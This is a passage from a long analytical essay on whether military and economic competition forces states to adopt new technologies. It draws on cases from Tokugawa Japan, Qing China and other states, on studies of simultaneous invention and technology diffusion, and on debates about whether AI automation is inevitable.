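But the sea was less of a barrier than this suggests. Japan sent over 150,000 men across the strait to Korea in 1592, and a neighbour with the same determination could have sent an army the other way, but none did after 1600. China's rulers were busy on their land frontiers, and the Europeans in Asia were few and far from home. Britain is also an island, but it had hostile powers just across a narrow sea and could never neglect its weapons for long.

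Peace within Japan was just as important. Warring lords would have had an arms race with each other, as they did in the sixteenth century. The Tokugawa could let their weapons stagnate because they had made sure that no lord was likely to acquire better ones.

The Tokugawa shoguns were also lucky that guns improved slowly in this period. The musket Britain gave its infantry in the 1720s was still in use, with small changes, more than a century later. Japan's matchlocks were slower and less reliable, particularly in the rain, but not hopelessly inferior. For most of the Tokugawa period, therefore, Japan lost less by keeping its old guns than it would have at almost any time since.

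Being an island was probably necessary for such a long pause, but not sufficient without Japan's other advantages. Several of these advantages disappeared in the 1840s. Rifles and explosive shells came into use, and steamships could enter a bay whatever the wind. The United States acquired California in 1848 and became more interested in the Pacific, where American whalers already hunted near Japan and wanted somewhere to take on supplies. Edo had grown up on a wide bay so that ships could bring it food, and this now made it one of the easiest capitals in the world to threaten from the water.

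## Other states under the same pressure

Britain had beaten China in the First Opium War more than ten years before Perry reached Edo. If military pressure were enough to make a state adopt its rivals' methods, China should have changed first. It was far larger and richer than Japan, and its emperor governed through officials who had passed competitive examinations, while the shogun directly ruled only about 15% of Japan. Yet in 1895 China lost a war to Japan. Comparing Japan with China and several other states helps separate the effects of pressure from whatever was peculiar to Japan.

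### China's arsenals and its late reforms

The treaty that ended the war in 1842 gave Britain Hong Kong and opened five Chinese ports to foreign trade. The Qing, the Manchu dynasty that had ruled since 1644, changed little in response. A second war, against Britain and France, ended with their troops in Beijing in 1860, and Russia took a vast area in the north-east around the same time. The dynasty was also fighting the Taiping rebels, who held much of southern China until their defeat in 1864.

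In the 1860s, a group of powerful Chinese officials began a programme they called self-strengthening. They built arsenals, shipyards and iron foundries, founded naval and military academies, and set up schools to translate Western works of science. By some measures China was ahead of Japan. Europeans and Japanese generally considered the Jiangnan Arsenal and the Fuzhou Shipyard more advanced than Japan's Yokosuka dockyard until the 1880s, according to the historian Benjamin Elman, cited in *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2016). Even in 1894, many observers thought the Chinese fleet had better guns than the Japanese.

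China changed much less outside the arsenals. The authorities had the country's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line, torn up in 1877 amid local unrest. The Empress Dowager Cixi, who dominated the court for most of this period, did not allow railway development until 1889. Taxes, schools and the examination system stayed much as they were.

After its defeat in 1895, China had to give up Taiwan and pay a huge indemnity. The defeat convinced many educated Chinese that buying weapons was not enough. In 1898, the young emperor announced sweeping reforms, but conservatives ended them with a coup after about a hundred days. Cixi called for reform herself in 1901, after foreign armies had occupied Beijing again. Her government then reorganised the army, created modern ministries, abolished the old examinations and set up provincial assemblies. In 1911, soldiers of the new army mutinied at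 Wuchang. The provinces declared independence, many of them led by their new assemblies, and the dynasty fell within months.

So the Qing had good reason to fear reform, just as the Tokugawa had good reason to fear armed lords. The shogunate took the risk and soon fell, while the Qing reformed half-heartedly and kept the throne for another fifty years after Beijing fell in 1860, although China lost wars and territory. A policy that weakens a country against its rivals may still be safer for its rulers.

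### Threats from two directions

Koyama and colleagues attribute the difference between China and Japan to geography. China's most dangerous enemies had always come overland from the north, and it kept its capital and much of its army there. After 1842 it also had to defend a long coast. Defending two distant frontiers from one centre takes an enormous army, which gives the government an incentive to let regional authorities defend their own. A small country like Japan gains more by pooling its resources.

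Their model represents a country as a line, with threats at one or both ends. A government's strength declines with distance from its base, and the cost of building that strength rises with its square. Each government also has a fixed cost of 10. In their numerical example, "Japan" is 2 units long and "China" is 18, and each unit pays 10 in tax. The formulas give these costs of defence for some sample threats:

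| Country and threat | Tax income | Cost with one government | Cost with two governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Japan", threat of 5 at both ends | 20 | 17 | 22 |
| "China", threat of 20 at one end | 180 | 44 | 54 |
| "China", threat of 20 at both ends | 180 | 770 | 88 |

"Japan" can afford its defence only if it unites. "China" does better with one government when it has one dangerous frontier, but when it has two dangerous frontiers, it can't pay for its defence unless it divides the work.

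Dividing the work makes reform harder. Each half of "China" now has strong forces near its frontier but little control over the interior, where landlords and officials can block a new tax or a land survey. If reform raised people's incomes by half, each government would collect 45 more in tax but have to spend about 157 more controlling the interior. Reform pays only if incomes rise much more, for example if they triple. In "Japan", a united government is already strong enough everywhere to carry out reform at no extra cost. So sensible Chinese officials could disagree about reform because they were unsure how much it would bring in.

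There is good evidence that the two frontiers competed for money. In 1874, two leading statesmen argued openly about which to fund. Li Hongzhang wanted to spend on the coast, while Zuo Zongtang wanted to recover Xinjiang in the far west, and the court backed Zuo's expensive campaign. Regional defence also led to the free-riding that Koyama and colleagues would expect. When French ships destroyed the Fuzhou fleet in 1884, Li kept his northern fleet out of the battle. Ten years later, the northern fleet fought Japan while the main southern fleet stayed away.

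But the model fits the past partly because its builders knew what they had to explain, and they chose its numbers for convenience. The provinces first acquired their own armies to fight the Taiping Rebellion, a domestic emergency. Russia is also an awkward case. In the 2018 version of their paper, Koyama and colleagues count the end of Tsarist Russia among the failures of large empires. Yet Russia faced threats on several frontiers and still built up heavy industry and a railway across Siberia before it collapsed in a world war that also destroyed the much smaller Austria-Hungary.

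### What the people in charge believed

Another explanation begins with Waltz's prediction that competing states will copy whatever works. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, accept that states face this pressure but argue that some recognise it much later than others, because the longer a state has been dominant, the more deeply its leaders and officials believe in its methods. China had been the strongest power in Asia for centuries, whereas Japan was used to China's dominance. Haym and Motin compare China to General Motors and Ford, which took many years to adapt to Toyota's methods in the 1980s.

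In the 1860s, most Chinese conservatives believed that China could defeat the Europeans if it really wished to. Neighbouring states still sent tribute to Beijing, which made China's position look stronger than it was. Some officials argued that a country with so many farmers had nothing to learn from European farming methods. The reformer Huang Zunxian thought the government could raise five or six times as much revenue and buy all the railways and modern weapons it needed, but most influential officials opposed tax reform until the end of the century. Japan's leaders argued about the pace of reform, but they quickly agreed that the old system had to end.

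Haym and Motin also object to purely geopolitical explanations. China had long land borders with expanding empires, so it should have been more anxious to reform than an island country was. This is a good reply to the claim that greater danger always produces more reform. It has less force against Koyama and colleagues, because in their model danger on two sides makes reform difficult for a large country.

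The argument from belief is partly circular. Haym and Motin use deeply rooted practices to explain why leaders and officials resist change, yet they identify those practices partly by how strong that resistance is. They can measure a state's past dominance separately, but two countries are too few to show that dominance was the cause.

The two explanations seem to fit different periods best. Belief helps explain why the Qing did so little between 1842 and 1860, when the coast was already in danger and the provinces were not yet so independent. Geography and weak local control better explain why reform failed after 1901, when the court finally wanted it. Haym and Motin attribute that failure to divided elites, but many provincial leaders were by then demanding faster change. They no longer needed Beijing, and pride in Chinese tradition had little to do with it.

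### The Ottomans, Korea, Siam and Ethiopia

The Ottoman Empire shows how long adoption can take when soldiers oppose it. European rivals had been taking its territory since the late seventeenth century. Sultan Selim III began to train a European-style army in the 1790s, but the Janissaries, the old infantry corps, deposed him in 1807. His cousin Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, destroyed the corps in 1826. After another defeat by Russia in 1828–29, the government began a long series of reforms in law, taxation and administration. Haym and Motin consider these reforms too late to save the empire, which ended in 1922. The reforms still had some value, since Ottoman troops held off Britain and France at Gallipoli in 1915 and officers from the same army founded the Turkish republic.

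Korea and Siam are test cases for whether a small state can save itself by reform. Japan sent warships to Korea and forced a treaty on it in 1876, much as Perry had done to Japan. Korea hired foreign instructors and reorganised its government, but China, Japan and Russia all interfered, and Japan annexed the country in 1910. Haym and Motin point out that a weak state has less reason to reform if even successful reform would leave it unable to resist its neighbours.

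Siam, now Thailand, had fewer people than Korea and stayed independent. King Chulalongkorn centralised the administration and built a modern army, but in 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up most of what is now Laos. Siam survived largely because Britain, which ruled Burma, and France, which ruled Indochina, both wanted a neutral country between them. In 1896 they agreed to respect the independence of its central region. Fazal found that buffer states were especially likely to disappear, but Siam's position helped it because its neighbours reached an agreement.

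Ethiopia adopted modern weapons with much less institutional reform than Japan. Emperor Menelik II bought large numbers of rifles from European suppliers, including Italy, while regional lords continued to raise most of his army. Imported guns were enough in March 1896, when he defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa so thoroughly that Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence. Forty years later, Italy returned with aircraft and poison gas and conquered the country, which had no industry that could make weapons to counter them.

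### Whether guns made the modern state

In China and Ethiopia, rulers acquired modern weapons without the institutions that accompanied them in Europe. Many historians have nevertheless argued that weapons produced those institutions. In Geoffrey Parker's influential version of this argument, cannon destroyed medieval castles, so Europeans built low, thick fortifications that could withstand them. Besieging these fortifications took larger armies, and paying for larger armies required more efficient governments.

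Morillo's *Guns and Government* (1995) tests whether guns led to large infantry armies and stronger government by comparing Europe with Japan. In Europe, guns and strong governments developed together over centuries, so it is hard to tell which caused which. But guns reached Japan suddenly in 1543. If guns caused these changes, the changes should have appeared in Japan some time after that date.

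Morillo found that stronger governments and larger armies had begun to appear in Japan before guns did. From the late fifteenth century, Japanese lords were replacing loose family alliances with paid followers, writing legal codes and taking closer control of villages. One lord, Asakura Toshikage, advised his successors in about 1481 that a sword worth 10,000 coins would not overcome a hundred men with spears worth 100 coins each. Armies usually numbered a few thousand at most in the 1460s and 1470s, but some lords had 10,000 men or more by the 1550s, when guns were still rare. Castles designed to resist guns came later, beginning with Azuchi in 1576.

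His explanation is that infantry can stand up to cavalry only if each man trusts his neighbour not to run. Soldiers usually build that trust through drill, and only a fairly strong government can gather enough men and feed them while they train. Lords who already had such infantry could simply give some of their archers muskets.

The argument is weakest on dates. Morillo concedes that there is little hard evidence about the size of armies just after the 1470s, and his firmest figures for individual lords come from 1559 and later. Few soldiers had guns even then, so guns are unlikely to have caused the growth, but the figures don't show how much armies had grown by 1543. The changes in government are better documented.

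Even if Morillo is right, his findings are compatible with much of the competition argument. He treats war between the lords as crucial, and notes that military technology largely stopped developing when the Tokugawa ended the fighting. His evidence suggests that rivalry changed governments first, and that the stronger governments then adopted guns. This counts against the idea that a weapon produces a particular kind of society.

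### Why Europe's guns improved faster

People fought wars all over the world, so rivalry alone doesn't explain why Europeans went on to improve guns more than anyone else. Philip Hoffman, an economic historian at Caltech, offered an explanation in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012). He modelled war as a tournament in which rulers pay to compete for a prize, such as territory or glory, and learn to make better weapons by using them.

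In the simplest version, two rulers compete for a prize worth *P*. Each pays a fixed cost *b* to enter and then buys military strength at a cost of *c* per unit. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total strength. If both enter, the total strength they buy is

*P* / (*c*₁ + *c*₂),

and the first ruler can expect to gain

*P* × [*c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)]² − *b*.

Suppose two rulers can fight over a prize worth 100, and entering the fight costs each of them 10. If military strength costs both rulers 1 per unit, they buy 50 units between them and each can expect to gain 15, so both fight. If it costs one ruler three times as much as the other, that ruler can expect to lose 3.75 by fighting and stays out. The stronger ruler then doesn't need a large army, and neither learns much about weapons.

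Close rivals may also learn slowly if they find it hard to raise taxes. If each unit of strength costs both rulers 2, they still fight and spend as much as before, but they get only 25 units of strength.

Western Europe had several rulers who commanded similar resources, could raise heavy taxes and fought constantly. Hoffman's earlier paper, *The politics and economics of Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (2008), argues that political incentives and military conditions prevented such a tournament in China, Japan, India and the Ottoman Empire. China was usually much stronger than its neighbours, and its most dangerous enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of limited use. In Japan, the Tokugawa victory ended the contest.

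Such a model is harder to test than its arithmetic might suggest, because nobody recorded what a victory was worth to Louis XIV. A review of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, calls its foundation "theoretical and (partially) empirical". But the model is useful for the competition argument because it explains why the same technology can advance quickly under one kind of rivalry and hardly at all under another. As in the race models, effort depends on how evenly matched the rivals are and what they can win.

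### The states that disappeared

Europeans conquered or colonised more than 80% of the world between 1492 and 1914, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016). Hoffman told the magazine that really only China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire had escaped by 1914. Siam and Ethiopia could be added, but the list is still very short, and people who study responses to Western pressure tend to focus on the states on it.

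Historians who look only at the states that survived can misjudge both how often states adopted new weapons and how well it worked. Suppose 100 states came under pressure, and 60 adopted the new weapons while 40 refused. If 20 of the adopters and 4 of the refusers survived, 83% of the survivors would be adopters. A historian who looked only at survivors would overestimate the share of states that had adopted the weapons, and might not notice that two-thirds of the adopters had fallen.

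Several Indian states also adopted new weapons and training. The rulers of Mysore, in the south, trained infantry on European lines and used iron-cased rockets that the British later copied. The Marathas, who controlled much of central India, had good artillery and battalions drilled by European officers. The British East India Company and its allies conquered Mysore in 1799 and defeated the Marathas in 1803. According to the competition argument, threatened states must adopt powerful technologies. These states did, but because they lost, people seldom mention them alongside Japan.

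The many defeats support the idea of selection, since states that fell behind often lost territory to those ahead. They are weaker evidence that pressure makes governments adopt what they need in time. The conditional version of the argument fits the weapons fairly well. China, the Ottoman Empire and Ethiopia all tried to obtain modern guns when a stronger enemy threatened them, and none had a good substitute or a reliable treaty. The argument is a much poorer fit for the taxes, schools and railways that would have made the guns more effective. China needed these as badly as Japan did, but its government put most of them off for forty years because the people who would have had to pay for them or lose power to them were a more immediate concern than the British navy.

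## Long-run data on invention and adoption

Studies of a few famous states don't show how typical those states were, so some researchers have counted hundreds of inventions or tracked technologies across nearly every country. The counts help show whether somebody will make a technology at all, while the studies of how technologies spread help show whether rivals then have to adopt them.

### Inventions made more than once

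On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. This is a well-known case of simultaneous invention, in which two or more people independently invent the same thing at about the same time. Such cases suggest that an invention depends less on its inventor than on what people already know.

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made an influential early list of inventions made independently by more than one person. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for the years 1420 to 1901. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a summary of their 1922 paper, gives the total as 148. At least six men claimed to have been the first to run a railway on electricity, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once people had railways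 and electric motors.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his reasons. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them independently. So these discoveries didn't depend on Cavendish's particular genius. Merton (1963) added that lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all drawn attention to multiple discoveries, which made the idea of multiple discovery a multiple discovery itself.

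Merton concluded that all discoveries are multiples in principle, meaning that more than one person would make each of them independently if publication didn't stop others from finishing the same work. He may be right, but his claim is hard to test because a discovery made only once doesn't count against it.

### The argument for a fixed order

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, draw the most sweeping conclusion from this evidence. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever they choose. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from reaching the bottom.

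Barnett and colleagues infer from two patterns that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. First, inventors often arrive at the same technology soon after it becomes possible. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently invented the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Second, civilisations with no contact have developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids, taxes and a hereditary nobility, as in Spain, although the peoples of Europe and the Americas had been separated for more than 10,000 years.

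They apply this to AI that replaces workers entirely, which they think is bound to come because it will be worth so much more than AI that only assists workers. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, since their company is trying to build such AI, and the essay ends by advertising for software engineers. Keller, who calls himself a technodeterminist, notes in *Water Above the Ocean* that the essay argues at length that technology determines what happens to society but offers almost nothing to show that the result will be good.

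Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, wrote a detailed reply, *Technocalvinism*, which names the position after John Calvin's doctrine that God decided in advance who would be saved. Drago points out that Calvin preached constantly anyway, and that people who really thought automation was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit anyone to bring it about. Recruiting people doesn't quite contradict a belief that automation is inevitable, because Barnett and colleagues think people can hasten automation.

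Drago's point about order is better. He accepts that nobody could have invented the internet before the industrial revolution, but says that people "do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields". Suppose new ways to attack and protect computer networks become feasible in the same year. A dozen people might independently invent each one, but which came first would still depend on funding. Simultaneous invention is evidence that a technology tends to appear once its prerequisites exist, but it is little evidence of which of two feasible technologies will come first. That order matters for differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

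Some inventions appear long after they become possible. Asterisk magazine describes a database of more than 1,550 technologies, with over 1,700 links between earlier and later ones. Hourglasses need blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East had about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. The database relies heavily on Wikipedia and usually records only the first time something was made, so it is better for finding such gaps than for measuring how common they are. In a more recent example, the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to the technology writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily.

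Barnett and colleagues could reply that people had water clocks and didn't badly need hourglasses. Later in their essay, they argue more narrowly that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute. This is close to the conditional version of the competition argument, and much easier to defend than a fixed order for all technologies. Drago objects that this narrower claim is unfalsifiable if people judge how decisive a technology was by whether it arrived.

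### How often it happens

A list of inventions that several people made independently can't show how common such inventions are, because it leaves out those made only once. A list of 150 might be drawn from 300 inventions or from 300,000. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* instead collects studies that start from a whole population of discoveries. Potter's later *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* does something similar for famous inventions, using a Wikipedia list of those that changed history.

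| What the researchers examined | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Current projects of 1,947 academics, surveyed in 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably too high |
| US patents that led to a dispute over who was first | about 0.02% |
| About 190 historic inventions, 1800–1970 | 38% |

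The last row counts only inventions that at least two people completed or nearly completed. Potter's figure rises to 55% if failed attempts and workable descriptions also count. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. Inventors in England and Scotland tried more than thirty times to build a mechanical reaper before Cyrus McCormick ran his in 1831.

Potter had to make many judgement calls, because it is often unclear whether a second inventor worked independently. For example, Thomas Hancock developed a way of vulcanising rubber, but apparently only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Still, errors of this kind can hardly explain the difference between 3% and 38%.

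Importance explains it better, because more people work on a problem when they can see that the answer will be valuable. Among the proteins in the table, those that several teams solved independently received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

Clancy also worked out what these rates imply if the original discoverer gives up. Suppose that each year there is a probability *p* that somebody else will make the discovery. The chance that nobody has made it after *t* years is

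(1 − *p*)^*t*.

If *p*, the yearly chance of the discovery being made, is 2.5%, the chance that it is still missing is 60% after 20 years and 28% after 50. If *p* is 10%, which Clancy suggests as a possible figure for an important idea, those chances fall to 12% and less than 1%. The calculation assumes that *p* is constant, but it could rise as knowledge accumulates or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. Clancy concludes that the discovery of fundamental ideas is robust, but the discovery of the smaller ideas that branch off from them is not.

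This gives some support to Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability. A technology that promises a large military advantage is likely to attract many inventors, so one scientist who refuses to work on it will probably only delay it. The main exceptions are ideas whose importance nobody recognises until later, because few people are looking for them.

### Inventions that nobody made

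Even a population study starts from inventions that somebody made, so it misses those that nobody did. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, two people will grab the same apple in 184 cases, three people will in 61, and nobody will touch 368 of the apples. Price found that Merton's counts of discoveries made by two, three or four people fitted this pattern fairly well.

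So people could miss more than a third of the things they could have invented, even in a world with many simultaneous inventions. The apple-picking comparison exaggerates the problem in one way, because inventors can try again every year and aren't blindfolded. But nobody can list the inventions that people have missed.

Lists of multiples have another limitation that matters more for policy. They show that an individual has little power to prevent an invention, but not how much power governments have if they act together. Bell and Gray lived in the same country, under the same patent law, and hoped to sell to the same customers. Gray's work is good evidence that the telephone would have been invented even if someone had persuaded Bell to stop, but it doesn't show what would have happened if a law had stopped both of them. The same is true of almost every multiple on these lists, since the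 inventors were free to work on the problem and expected some reward for solving it.

### Histories that ran separately

Kevin Kelly argues in *Progression of the Inevitable* that technology follows a set course, but he concedes that convincing proof would require running history more than once. Isolated societies are the closest thing to such reruns, and they differ more than Barnett and colleagues' comparison suggests.

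The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs. He also lists technologies that people lost, such as Roman concrete and a Greek astronomical calculator from the second century BC, which no known machine matched in complexity until the fourteenth century AD. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states of their own. Drago suggests that they lacked the kind of competition that produces states. If so, the absence of states there supports the competition argument, even though it is evidence against a fixed order.

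Some of the similarities aren't independent either. Barnett and colleagues note that the Spanish and the Aztecs both used zero, but the Spanish got it from India through the Arabs. Europe, North Africa and Asia exchanged ideas for thousands of years, so comparing Spain with Mexico is close to comparing two cases, however many similarities there are.

Maas warns in *No True Scotland* that the choice of which societies to study can determine the result. If people recognise a "civilisation" by its stone monuments, roads and standing army, then all civilisations will have developed them by definition. Cahokia, a large and powerful society in North America, had no writing, so a definition that required writing would exclude it. The historical record also favours things that last. In the second century, the Kushans built wooden towers hundreds of feet tall at what is now Peshawar, but lightning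 eventually burned them down.

Clancy describes two modern cases in which politics separated scientists who had been in close contact. During the First World War, the share of citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared the titles of scientific papers and found that the two sides' topics moved further apart with each year of the war. The topics stopped diverging after the war but didn't fully converge again.

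The Cold War lasted much longer, and when it ended, American mathematicians discovered that Soviet colleagues had worked for decades on subjects they had hardly touched. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he turned to a Soviet mathematician. Yet Borjas and Doran (2012) found little change in the total number of American mathematics papers, or in how often other mathematicians cited them, after Soviet work arrived. This fits Clancy's picture of a sturdy trunk and variable branches, although the Iron Curtain was never completely closed and the most important results may have crossed it.

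A nuclear war might also have left the two sides of the Cold War with no later history to compare. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Critics of Mechanize use such moments to argue that a few acts matter far more than all the rest, so small differences can send history down very different paths. *Human agency at stake* replies that this relies too much on individual will to explain history, and that automation is inevitable anyway. Petrov's decision is good evidence that people's choices can affect the outcome, but weaker evidence against the claim about the order of invention, because he was deciding whether to believe a warning, and engineers had built the missiles long before.

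### Arms arrive before factories

Adoption is easier to study than invention, because researchers can list the countries that have not yet adopted a technology. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. It estimates when each country started using a technology from the shape of the curve of its use over time. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

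A lag of 45 years looks too long if economic competition quickly forces every country to keep up. But most of the countries that lagged were poor, and Comin and Hobijn's data don't show whether a country adopted railways late because it didn't want them or because it couldn't pay for them. The dates are also estimates from a model, and the 15 technologies all eventually spread widely, so the average excludes any that most countries permanently rejected.

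Hariri and Wingender (2024), in *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, assembled data on the arms technology of all countries since 1850. They measured how far each country was behind the world's leaders in weapons and in economic development. In Western Europe the two gaps went together. In the other five regions they compared, most countries were far closer to the leaders in weapons than in development, because non-Western countries had generally adopted new arms much faster than other new technology.

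The competition argument would predict this pattern, since falling behind in weapons is more dangerous than falling behind in spinning machines. The pattern also matches nineteenth-century China, where the government built modern arsenals decades before it allowed railway development.

But there are at least two other explanations. A ruler can buy rifles with a single order, whereas a country can't industrialise until thousands of people have changed how they work. A ruler may also want the rifles for use at home. Hariri and Wingender argue that modern arms let rulers entrench themselves before their subjects were strong enough to demand reform, and that this led to less democracy, more repression and more corrupt officials. To test whether the arms were a cause, they used the timing of new weapons and the geographical pattern of their spread. This supports their claim about the political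 effects of the arms, but it doesn't show why rulers bought them. To find that out, somebody would have to check whether countries with dangerous neighbours armed sooner than countries without them.

### Who gets the new weapons

Peter Turchin and colleagues came closer to such a test in *Rise of the War Machines* (2021), which covers almost 10,000 years before the Industrial Revolution. They used Seshat, a database of past societies compiled by historians and archaeologists, and measured military technology by the kinds of weapons, armour, fortifications and transport animals a society had. They then looked for factors that predicted an increase in this measure.

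The invention and adoption of new technologies depended on the size of the world's population, a society's connections to places where others were inventing and adopting new methods, and earlier breakthroughs such as ironworking and horse riding. The size of the society's own population and territory, and the sophistication of its government, had no major effect.

So a small chiefdom near the steppe could have better military technology than a large, well-governed state far from it. This suggests that pressure or ideas from outside mattered more than anything a ruler did at home. A society close to mounted archers could copy them because they were attacking it or because it could see how they did it, and a measure of how connected societies were can't separate the two. The data are also thin for early periods, when it is hard to tell whether a society had no leather armour or had armour that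 rotted.

Turchin's variables describe the societies more than the weapons. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz considered what is needed to adopt the weapons. His theory is that an innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive, and even more slowly if armed forces have to reorganise to use it. His four cases were aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, the battleship fleets of the early twentieth century, and suicide attacks by terrorist groups.

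Aircraft carriers are hard to adopt because they are very expensive and because a navy that has always promoted battleship officers has to learn to rely on pilots. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and any navy could see what it was, but only the United States, Japan and Britain fought the Second World War with large carrier forces. Suicide attacks are cheap, but groups with long-established methods, such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland, mostly didn't adopt them, while newer groups did.

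Horowitz studied only four cases, and organisational readiness is difficult to measure without looking at who succeeded. He used signs such as an organisation's age and its spending on experiments. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2014) challenged his account of suicide attacks and pointed to groups' tactical incentives instead.

If Horowitz is broadly right, the conditional version of the competition argument must also require that a state be able to adopt the technology. A state that lacks this ability may fail to adopt even when the advantage is large and immediate and there is no substitute or treaty. A historian who counts non-adopters as evidence of free choice will therefore overestimate how much choice there was. A historian could also underestimate it, because a government that could have afforded a weapon may find it convenient to claim that it couldn't.

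### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Carriers and rifles each do a fairly narrow job. Economists call the steam engine, electricity and the computer "general-purpose technologies". Such technologies keep improving for a long time, are used almost everywhere, and need changes in other technologies to reach their full value. Factories, for example, got the most from electricity only after engineers developed machine tools with their own motors.

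Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, studied how general-purpose technologies affect military strength. They focused on electricity in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and compared it with the submarine, a narrower technology from the same period. They relied mostly on historical accounts, with some figures on how much electricity countries produced.

The practical electric generator dates from 1866 and the transformer from 1886, but electricity took many decades to spread through the armed forces. It changed communications, fortifications, transport and the control of weapons. It also made industry more productive, so countries could manufacture more arms. Hardly anyone could have predicted all these effects at the start.

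The military benefits of electricity went mainly to countries that already had strong electrical industries. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 and kept pace with Britain in adopting submarines. But it did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930, and it could not electrify its forces as extensively as Britain did. Ding and Dafoe use this to dispute the idea that general-purpose technologies spread quickly and help weaker countries catch up.

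Their evidence has limits. Electricity is a single case, and Britain and Russia differed in so many ways that the submarine comparison can rule out only some of the other explanations. Military effectiveness is much harder to measure than economic output, especially when a technology affects it indirectly through factories.

The case still complicates the claim that governments adopt a technology because they foresee defeat without it. If nobody can foresee the military effects, fear of them can't be the main reason for adoption. Ding and Dafoe note that business, not military spending, began the development of both steam engines and electricity. A country that electrified its factories for profit gained military strength it hadn't planned for, and by the time the military advantage was obvious, a country that had waited for it was decades behind.

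The pressure to adopt a general-purpose technology is weak in any one year but hard to escape in the long run. A state that bans a particular weapon gives up only that weapon, but a state that refused electricity would have given up electric lighting, telephones and cheaper goods, and it couldn't have made up the loss by buying generators when a war came.

In a paper finished in 2022, Ding and Dafoe think that AI may be a technology of this kind, and that its largest military effects may therefore come slowly and through industry. The comparison with electricity needs care, partly because electricity could spread only after power stations and cables were built, whereas much of AI can reach its users over existing networks.

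## Weapons that states limited or gave up

A single weapon should be easier to refuse than electricity, but states compete hardest over weapons, and a government that misjudges which ones it needs may lose a war. Cases in which states refused powerful weapons and came to no harm would therefore seriously weaken the argument that competition forces adoption.

Barnett and colleagues respond to many examples of restraint by arguing that a technology is easy to restrict when something else does the same job about as well and nearly as cheaply. Countries that turn away from nuclear power, for instance, can burn coal or gas. They consider nuclear weapons the "true test", because no conventional weapon comes close to them, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They also cite the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed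 within five years as the software spread over the internet. They concede that people may be able to delay such technologies or regulate their use, but they don't think people can do without them.

Drago replies that people can create substitutes. Renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had supported it for years. A few weapons now have substitutes too. Accurate conventional missiles and bombs can destroy some of the targets that armies once planned to hit with small nuclear weapons, which probably made it easier for the United States to withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons after 1991. But nobody has found a conventional substitute for the threat to destroy an enemy's cities within hours.

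### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963, four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. John F. Kennedy told reporters that month that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and he imagined a future president facing as many as 25 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963).

China tested a bomb in 1964, Israel probably had one by 1967, and India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, so there were at most seven nuclear states by 1975. Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons later. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) now counts nine nuclear states.

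Kennedy said this would happen "unless we are successful", and he was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, though people often cite his numbers as a failed forecast. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The small number of nuclear states could mean that the diplomacy worked or that the danger was smaller than Kennedy thought.

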